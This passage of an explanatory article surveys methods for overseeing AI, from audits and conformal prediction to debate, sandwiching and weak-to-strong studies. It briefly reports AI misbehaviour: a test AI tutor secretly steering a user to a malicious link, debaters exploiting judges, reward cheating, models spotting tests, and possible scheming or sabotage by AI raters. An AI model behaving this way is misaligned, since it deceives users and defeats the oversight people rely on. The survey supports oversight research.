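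Peng and colleagues said this sort of record could make a rule for combining two opinions workable. The record goes out of date if the patients, software or clinicians change, and a hospital that stops recording independent human decisions will have no data to update it.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a system's scores into a list of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the list contains the right one. Suppose software assigns a retinal photograph a probability for each of three grades: no disease, mild disease, and disease that needs referral. A clinic takes a calibration set of 19 photographs whose correct grades it knows and notes the probability the software gave to each correct grade. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and finds that the 18th is 25%. For each new patient, it then lists every grade to which the software gives at least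 25%.

| | No disease | Mild | Needs referral | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 92% | 6% | 2% | No disease |
| Patient B | 45% | 40% | 15% | No disease or mild |
| Patient C | 38% | 22% | 40% | No disease or needs referral |

The clinic can accept the single answer for patient A and have a person grade the photographs of B and C. If new patients come from the same population as the 19 others, the lists will contain the correct grade at least 90% of the time. This is because the probability the software gives to a new patient's correct grade is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, and in 18 of them it is high enough for the list to include that grade. The 90% figure holds even if the software is poor, though poor software will produce longer lists. A real clinic would use hundreds of photographs, because with only 19 the threshold depends heavily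 on which ones it chose.

This guarantee is easy to overtrust because it covers all lists together. The single answers, which the clinic would act on without a human check, may be wrong more than 10% of the time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 lists omit the correct grade. If 500 of the lists have more than one grade and always include the correct one, all 100 errors are among the 500 single answers, so 20% of those are wrong.

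The guarantee can also hide poor accuracy in a subgroup. If the lists are right for only 50% of a group that makes up 2% of patients, but for 91% of the other patients, they are still right for just over 90% overall. The clinic can calibrate separately for that group, but it has to know that the group matters and have enough graded photographs from it. The guarantee can also fail if new cases differ from the calibration set (a distribution shift).

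### Random audits

A random audit selects cases regardless of the system's confidence, so it can find errors the system made with high confidence. Suppose a system handles 50,000 cases a year and gets 250 (0.5%) wrong. If a hospital checks 1,000 at random against a reference standard, it should find about five errors. Five errors would be consistent with a true error rate from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The audit gives a rough measure of the system's accuracy, but it leaves about 245 of the 250 errors uncorrected.

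Suppose that 2% of the cases belong to a subgroup in which the system is wrong 10% of the time. That subgroup accounts for 100 of the 250 errors, but the audit will include only about 20 of its cases. The chance that the system is correct on all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. On average, the auditors will find two errors in the subgroup and three elsewhere.

The hospital would learn more by sampling the groups separately. If it checked 500 cases from the subgroup and 500 from the rest, it should find about 50 errors in the subgroup and one or two in the rest. That is ten checks per subgroup error, compared with 200 in the purely random audit. To estimate the overall error rate, the hospital must then weight each group's error rate by its share of all cases. It should also keep some purely random checks, because the worst subgroup may be one nobody has thought of.

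An audit should include outputs that staff overruled, because otherwise it cannot detect underreliance. Knowing about the audit may also change how staff behave. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance. A single audit can't detect a later decline, which is why regulators require post-market surveillance of medical devices and why the EDITH trial is also concerned with later decline.

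### A second method with different weaknesses

A second method may expose an error that nobody can detect by looking at the output, provided it fails in different circumstances from the first. The Royal Majesty's radio receiver, for example, would still have worked when the GPS cable separated. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of retinal photographs, makes the same point about arbitration by human readers, which can correct the AI's errors only if the readers do not share them.

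People may also examine an AI's opinion more critically than a colleague's. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared human second readers whose first reader was an AI with those whose first reader was another human. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But second readers also dismissed some cancers that the AI had correctly flagged. Final accuracy was lower with the AI (80.8%) than without it (85.0%), mainly because the AI's threshold produced more false alarms.

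Laboratory confirmation is the strongest second method for a predicted protein or material, but it is often too expensive to use on every prediction. A laboratory can reserve it for predictions it is about to spend a lot of money on. But if the laboratory measures only the highest-scoring candidates, the optimizer's curse will make the system look worse than it is, so the laboratory should also measure some candidates chosen at random.

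### Machine-checked proofs

Checking takes much less effort in mathematics. In a language such as Lean, a proof is a series of steps so explicit that a small program can confirm that each follows from the rules. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that solved three problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, writes its proofs in Lean. A mathematician needs to trust only the checking program, which is far simpler than AlphaProof and has been examined by many people, and she doesn't have to understand how AlphaProof found the proof.

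Someone who relies on a formal proof also has to make sure that the formal statement means what she intended. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and someone who overlooks this may prove the wrong statement. Experts translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. A formal proof can also show that a program meets a written specification, but it can't show that a shadow on a scan is cancer, because nobody can define cancer as a formal property of the image.

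### Hard limits on actions

When a system controls equipment directly, an operator may have no time to check each action. Hard limits on what the system can do reduce the harm from a wrong decision even if nobody detects it. In 2018 DeepMind described an AI system that controlled the cooling of Google data centres. Every five minutes it predicted how different settings would affect energy use and future temperatures. It discarded actions if its confidence in them was too low and checked the rest against safety limits set by the operators. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen action against the limits again. Operators could take back control at any time, and conventional rules would then run the cooling.

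DeepMind reported energy savings of about 30%. It had kept the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, and acknowledged that this gave up some savings. Such limits work when engineers know in advance which conditions are dangerous and can measure them. They would not help much in screening, because sending a patient home is a normal action that is harmful only if she is ill.

### AI checkers that defer to tools

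If people cannot check a specialist system's outputs, another AI might check them instead. For instance, some researchers propose having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. But an AI checker can also rely too much on the output it is supposed to check.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave language models short pieces of code and asked whether each contained a security flaw. The models also received notes from a static analyser, a specialist tool that examines code without running it. Liu and Gao changed some of the notes so that they listed a safety check the code lacked (a false assurance) or listed an existing check as missing (a false alarm). The models could have found either mistake by reading the code.

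False assurances lowered the share of flaws detected by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same code. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations and raised it in two. After a false alarm, the models usually went to the flagged line and found the check. After a false assurance, they more often repeated the claim without verifying it, as when a radiologist misses an abnormality on an unmarked image.

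The overtrust came mostly from not checking the analyser's claims. When Liu and Gao asked one model specifically to verify each claim, it rejected 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. But it also rejected 45% of the analyser's true warnings, so a checker of this kind can trust a tool too little.

Presenting the assurances as claims to verify at first raised accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%, but on new code the gain was small enough to be due to chance. A separate checking step did better. One call to the model compared the notes with the code, and a second call judged the code after seeing which claims had failed. In a test planned in advance, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. A second model's increase from 78% to 84% was not statistically significant. Having the model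 judge the code before it saw the notes, much like deciding first, helped little against false assurances.

Liu and Gao invented the false notes, so the results do not show how often a real analyser would mislead a model. The results still support testing an AI checker with both false reassurances and false alarms before a hospital or software company relies on it.

### Costs and underreliance

The table applies some of these measures to a system that handles 50,000 cases a year. The amounts of planting, AI-free work and auditing are examples, and the deferral figures use the Dutch rate.

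| Measure | Main cost | Risk that correct outputs go to waste |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | A full human reading of all 50,000 cases | People reject more of them |
| Planting test cases (1%) | 500 extra readings | People may reject more if the system seems worse than it is |
| Working without AI one day in ten | 5,000 cases without the AI's help | Staff cannot use them on those days |
| Deferring uncertain cases | Two human readings for about 31,000 cases | Low for the 19,000 cases the AI decides |
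| Random audit (2%) | 1,000 checks against a reference standard | Little direct effect |
| Second method | 50,000 further results, and a decision on each disagreement | A weaker method may overrule a better one |

Deferral is the only measure in the table that saves human work, so a hospital short of radiologists will find it attractive. But it also means that people no longer review the cases where a confident error would occur. The hospital could use the time saved for a larger audit of those cases.

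Measures that ask users to think harder also assume that they can judge the case. The nurse in the diabetes clinic cannot, so deciding before she sees the software's result would only add a guess, and a heatmap would mean little to her. She can refer patients whose results are uncertain, but she depends on someone elsewhere to audit the photographs the software has cleared and find the errors it made with high confidence.

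## Experiments on supervising AI that is better than its supervisor

The nurse in the diabetes clinic needs an eye specialist to judge a retinal photograph. If an AI system became better than every human at some task, no specialist could check its work unaided. Researchers who worry about this mostly have in mind general-purpose AI, such as chatbots that can write software, answer medical questions and do many other things. They use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge unaided.

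### Sandwiching

To test a supervision method, researchers need to know whether it led people to the right answers, which is hard if nobody knows them. In 2021 Cotra proposed practising on tasks where the AI is better than some people but not all, in *the case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) describes the resulting design, called sandwiching. Non-experts use the method to supervise a model more capable than they are, and experts who can reliably judge the output then score it. A better method brings the non-experts closer to what experts would have achieved.

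For example, people with no medical training might try to get good health advice from a chatbot, and doctors would grade the advice. Cotra agreed with a commenter that the experts should take no part in training the model. Another commenter suggested that an easy way to create non-experts is to give capable people too little time or withhold some of the facts from them.

A third commenter was sceptical, and compared the task to drawing up a contract. A business owner knows what she wants and her lawyer knows the law, but neither has the other's knowledge. People have dealt with this problem for centuries, yet the commenter still expected that an owner who was also a legal expert would get a much better contract.

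In an encouraging early result from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who consulted an AI model did better than the model alone or people working without it, both on exam questions and questions about long texts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies on subjects where the participants were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. Participants saw opposing arguments in one study and received guidance on their research in the other, but neither kind of help gave an overall advantage. These participants had little to add, and without a contribution from the human, a pair can't do better than a very accurate model.

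People who cannot name the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure that it isn't heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) uses such judgements to estimate an AI's accuracy when nobody knows the right answers. In a simple version, each question has four possible answers, and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones at random. If the AI's answer is wrong, there is a one-in-three chance that the specialist rules it out, so if specialists rule out 5% of the AI's answers, its error rate is about 15%. The estimated error rate will be too low if the specialists tend to overlook the same mistakes as the AI.

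### Weak-to-strong generalisation

In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used a weak AI model to stand in for the human supervisor. The weak model answered a set of questions, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained a stronger model on those answers. The strong model usually did better than the weak one, which it could not have done by simply copying its answers. This was apparently because the strong model could already do much of the task and the training drew that ability out.

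The researchers measured how much of the gap between the two models the training recovered:

(strong model trained on weak answers − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model is 60% accurate and the strong model reaches 90% when trained on correct answers. If the strong model reaches 75% when trained on the weak model's answers, it has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 with a supervisor about as capable as the much older GPT-2, but the researchers had to encourage it to keep confident answers that contradicted the supervisor's. GPT-4 recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

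Burns and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 had been trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks. A future system might have no such examples for work that no human can do. It might also learn to imitate human mistakes more readily than a weak model's. Even if the method works, the supervisor cannot tell which of the strong model's answers are right.

Later experiments tested whether a weak AI can catch a stronger one misbehaving or arguing for something false. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues ran such tests in 2025 using four games, including a debate and a search for a flaw hidden in computer code. Oversight succeeded most often in the debate, but in every game it succeeded less often when the overseen system was stronger.

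### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that two equally capable AI systems should argue for opposite answers while a human or a weaker AI judges. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. A judge who could not find the flaw in an argument alone might recognise it once the opposing system pointed it out.

In the first tests, in 2022, short debates did not help people answer questions about long texts. Debate worked better when the debaters could quote from a text the judge couldn't read. In a 2024 experiment of this kind by Khan and colleagues, human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. But Kenton and colleagues found the same year that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly when no text was hidden from the judge.

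A quotation can make up for a judge's inability to read the text, but no quotation may be enough to help a judge who doesn't understand the subject. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested a situation closer to the second. They chose ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic passenger aircraft, and had one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argue for a true statement and another for a false one. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic.

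Judges chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards. The improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but guessing would be right half the time. The percentages imply about 92 judges, too few to be sure that 57.6% is better than guessing. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 51% to 58%, but that gain could easily be due to chance. Combining several judges in a weighted vote produced the best result, 65.3%.

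In another condition, judges questioned a single AI adviser, and their accuracy did not improve (51% before and 49% after). That is unsurprising, because the researchers had each adviser argue for the false statement in one run and the true one in another. The result therefore does not show that debate would be better than listening to a specialist system that is right 99% of the time.

Replacing the human judges with weaker AI models gave mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. On panels of similar AI judges, members in the minority were more likely to give up a correct answer than an incorrect one. The pattern reversed on diverse panels.

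Researchers have also begun to train models using debate. Carro and colleagues cite one experiment in which this reduced cheating on the training objective. In another they cite, it improved mathematical accuracy, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) says there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods in production, though companies do not publish everything they do.

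### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked when people and AI together can judge an AI's output better than either alone. They had online workers and an AI rater check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's chatbot Gemini for accuracy. The AI rater split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations as evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. The researchers used its most common verdict and took the share of attempts that reached it as the rater's confidence.

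The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences. Individual workers were right 75.1% of the time, and their majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. The researchers replaced the AI's verdict with the workers' majority vote on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower. On those sentences, the vote was right 71.3% of the time and the AI was right 60.5% of the time, so the change raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

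The method worked because the AI's confidence was fairly well calibrated and because hard sentences lowered the workers' accuracy less than the AI's. But it could not correct errors the AI made with high confidence. The published figures imply that the AI made about 236 errors, about 125 of them in the 1,638 sentences where its verdict was final.

Next, the researchers tested whether the AI could help the workers with the 280 sentences that had been difficult for it. They divided workers among ten versions of the task, one with no help and nine with different parts of the AI's output. The table shows how often individual workers were right in some of these versions.

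| What workers saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Significantly worse than with no help |
| Two contrasting arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

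Workers who saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or its confidence relied on it too much, even though the instructions repeatedly warned them that it could be wrong. Showing workers only search results and quotations was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy on these sentences. It helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when the AI was wrong. The AI may sometimes have found good evidence but drawn the wrong conclusion from it, in which case a worker who saw only the evidence could still draw the right one.

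In the contrasting-arguments version, workers saw one full set of evidence and reasoning for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate". This prevented the overreliance that a single set caused, but also removed the benefit. Jain and colleagues suggest that workers may have ignored the arguments, which were twice as long as any other form of help. The researchers also had not trained the AI to argue both sides, so a better debate might have helped more.

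In a further round, a majority vote of workers who saw the quotations raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Some of that gain probably came from practice, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. By the last round, individual workers without help were right 82.7% of the time on the full set. Quotations no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than having no help. Assistance that works for novices can therefore make them less accurate once they are good at the task.

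The researchers treated the answers of especially careful human raters as correct, so the study could not have shown the AI to be better than those raters. Jain and colleagues expect such studies to become harder as AI improves, because nobody will be able to supply reliable answers to score against.

### A test across several kinds of task

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods on a much wider range of questions. Some required scientific knowledge or careful reading of a long story, and others asked whether the AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. On the 952 test questions, the AI model GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of online workers 49.9%. Using confidence to choose between their answers gave 69.3%, a gain far too small for the study to distinguish from chance.

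The workers were right and the AI wrong on 85 questions, so a perfect choice between their answers could have reached 77.8% accuracy. But the method gave only nine of those questions to the workers, because the AI's average confidence on the other 76 was 70%. On the questions about suspicious behaviour, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

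The researchers also tested two kinds of help on the questions the AI was least confident about. They report results for 122 of these questions, 46 of which the AI had answered correctly and 76 incorrectly. Some workers saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. For other workers, the AI split the question into parts, answered the parts it was confident about and asked the workers to answer the rest. It then combined these answers into a final answer.

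| | AI right (46 questions) | AI wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers without help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Workers who saw two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into parts | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Workers clearly benefited from seeing two answers when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was about five points and could be due to chance. Workers adopted one of the AI's suggestions 77% of the time when its main answer was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. When the main answer was wrong, a few of the workers who adopted a suggestion still answered correctly, presumably because the AI's second suggestion was right.

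Xu and colleagues call this overreliance, but their evidence is weaker than the DeepMind study's. When the AI was wrong, the workers did no worse on average than they had without help, but they had been right on fewer than one in five of these questions, so they had few correct answers to abandon. Even the difference between the 17-point and five-point gains could be due to chance, judging by the published figures.

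Splitting the question made no significant difference in either group, and its effect varied greatly by task. It seemed to help with questions that required looking up several facts in turn. It also helped with long stories, but the AI answered almost all the parts of those questions itself, and the final answers were only as accurate as those the AI gave working alone.

On the questions about suspicious behaviour, every final answer was wrong. In one transcript, an AI tutor secretly tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten questions on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, and none about whether the tutor could be trusted. The workers could not catch what GPT-5-mini had left out. There were only a few questions of this kind, and Xu and colleagues think better instructions might solve the problem.

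The workers in this study were also less accurate than the AI on the questions that were hardest for it (28.4% against 37.7%), whereas the DeepMind workers were more accurate than their AI. The workers in this study were not experts in the subjects, and experts might have contributed more. The rules also let workers use the internet and other AI tools, so even those without help from GPT-5-mini may have had some from another model.

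### Chess players and their engines

In 1998 the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in a match where both could consult a computer. It ended in a 3–3 draw, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of humans and machines, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good process for working with the machine could matter more than skill at chess.

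For some years, teams of humans and chess programs could beat a program playing alone. Human supervision then stopped adding anything to ordinary play, because the programs became so strong that a human who changes their moves is now much more likely to make the game worse than better.

People still need to check a system after they can no longer improve its decisions. Human players could not have improved KataGo's ordinary moves in Go either, yet other researchers went looking for a serious weakness in the program and found one. Chess also has fixed rules and an undisputed result, so a player can see that a program wins without understanding its moves, and everyone agrees that winning is the goal.

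Jain and colleagues argue that this last condition will not hold for general AI, because people's values change and people are by definition right about what they want. An AI might predict their wishes very well in familiar situations, but someone would still have to ask them about new ones. This gives humans a lasting role in setting goals, though not necessarily in checking whether work achieves them.

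### Do narrow systems predict how people will supervise general ones?

Some of the human behaviour seen with specialist systems seems to carry over. Like the clinicians in earlier experiments, the workers in the DeepMind study did worse when they saw a wrong verdict, and a confidence score did not prevent this. As in breast screening, deferring uncertain cases did not correct the AI's confident errors. The same people could well behave similarly with a more capable system, since neither problem depends on how many other tasks the AI can do.

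The strongest reasons to doubt the comparison concern the systems themselves. Cotra regards AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself, as a poor model for the problem, even though it makes moves that top players might not recognise as good. This is because its developers could train it on wins and losses, and there is no such simple signal for good health advice. Much of the medical software in this field can also learn from an eventual outcome, such as a biopsy or a later cancer. But someone who asks a general system for a ten-year economic plan may never find out whether a different plan would have been better.

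A mammography program also has no aims of its own, so a hospital has to ask only whether it is effective. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers handing nearly all the work of developing safe AI to AI systems. It argues that this will go well only if the systems are effective at the work and are not scheming against the people who rely on them. Jain and colleagues likewise warn that future AI raters might sabotage the rating process, and say that people should not fully trust these raters without better ways to monitor them.

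Such behaviour would undermine the best safeguard available for narrow systems, measuring their accuracy on a sample of cases. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, which could lead testers to miss dangerous capabilities. Medical software can also do worse in a clinic than in a trial, but this happens because the patients or scanners differ, not because the software has detected the trial.

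General systems can offer kinds of help that a system that only scores mammograms cannot. Carro and colleagues interpret their results as support for using debate to help humans oversee more capable AI. A commenter on Cotra's post suggested having the model work in steps that people can follow, for example by using recorded searches instead of its memory. Quotations helped in the DeepMind study, which supports this idea, at least for facts that someone can look up.

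The most favourable evidence comes from a trivia tournament reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). The 23 experienced players worked in teams with AI agents that gave answers, confidence scores and explanations. Teams were right 42.8% of the time before they saw the AI's answers and 81.7% afterwards. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and always picking the better of a team's two AI answers would have given 77.6%. With practice, players got better at choosing between AI teammates that disagreed. They missed correct AI answers (3.9% of opportunities) more often than wrong ones misled them (1.7%).

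The players could judge many of the answers once they saw them, and the question writers had chosen questions on which humans and AI had different strengths. Neither condition would hold for an AI that surpassed its users at everything relevant. People abandoned wrong answers more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question, but superficial features, such as the presence of quotations, also swayed them, even though these were not the best signs of a correct answer.

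When a team had two AI teammates and one agreed with the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. General systems that check one another may also agree on wrong answers, especially if developers trained them on much the same text.

Cotra, who argues for practising on today's models, describes supervising a model that is better than its users at one thing as a small-scale version of the long-term problem. Her argument does not require the comparison to be perfect. One commenter objected that a project judged entirely by human feedback would reward output that looks good without being good. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem, but thought trying to solve it on tasks with expert graders could lead to methods that go beyond such feedback.

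An organisation risks adopting human oversight before anyone has shown that its reviewers can do the job. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, cites research showing that mandatory human review can give false assurance when the reviewers cannot perform the check. A company could test its reviewers in advance by planting cases with known answers, but not for work that nobody can grade.
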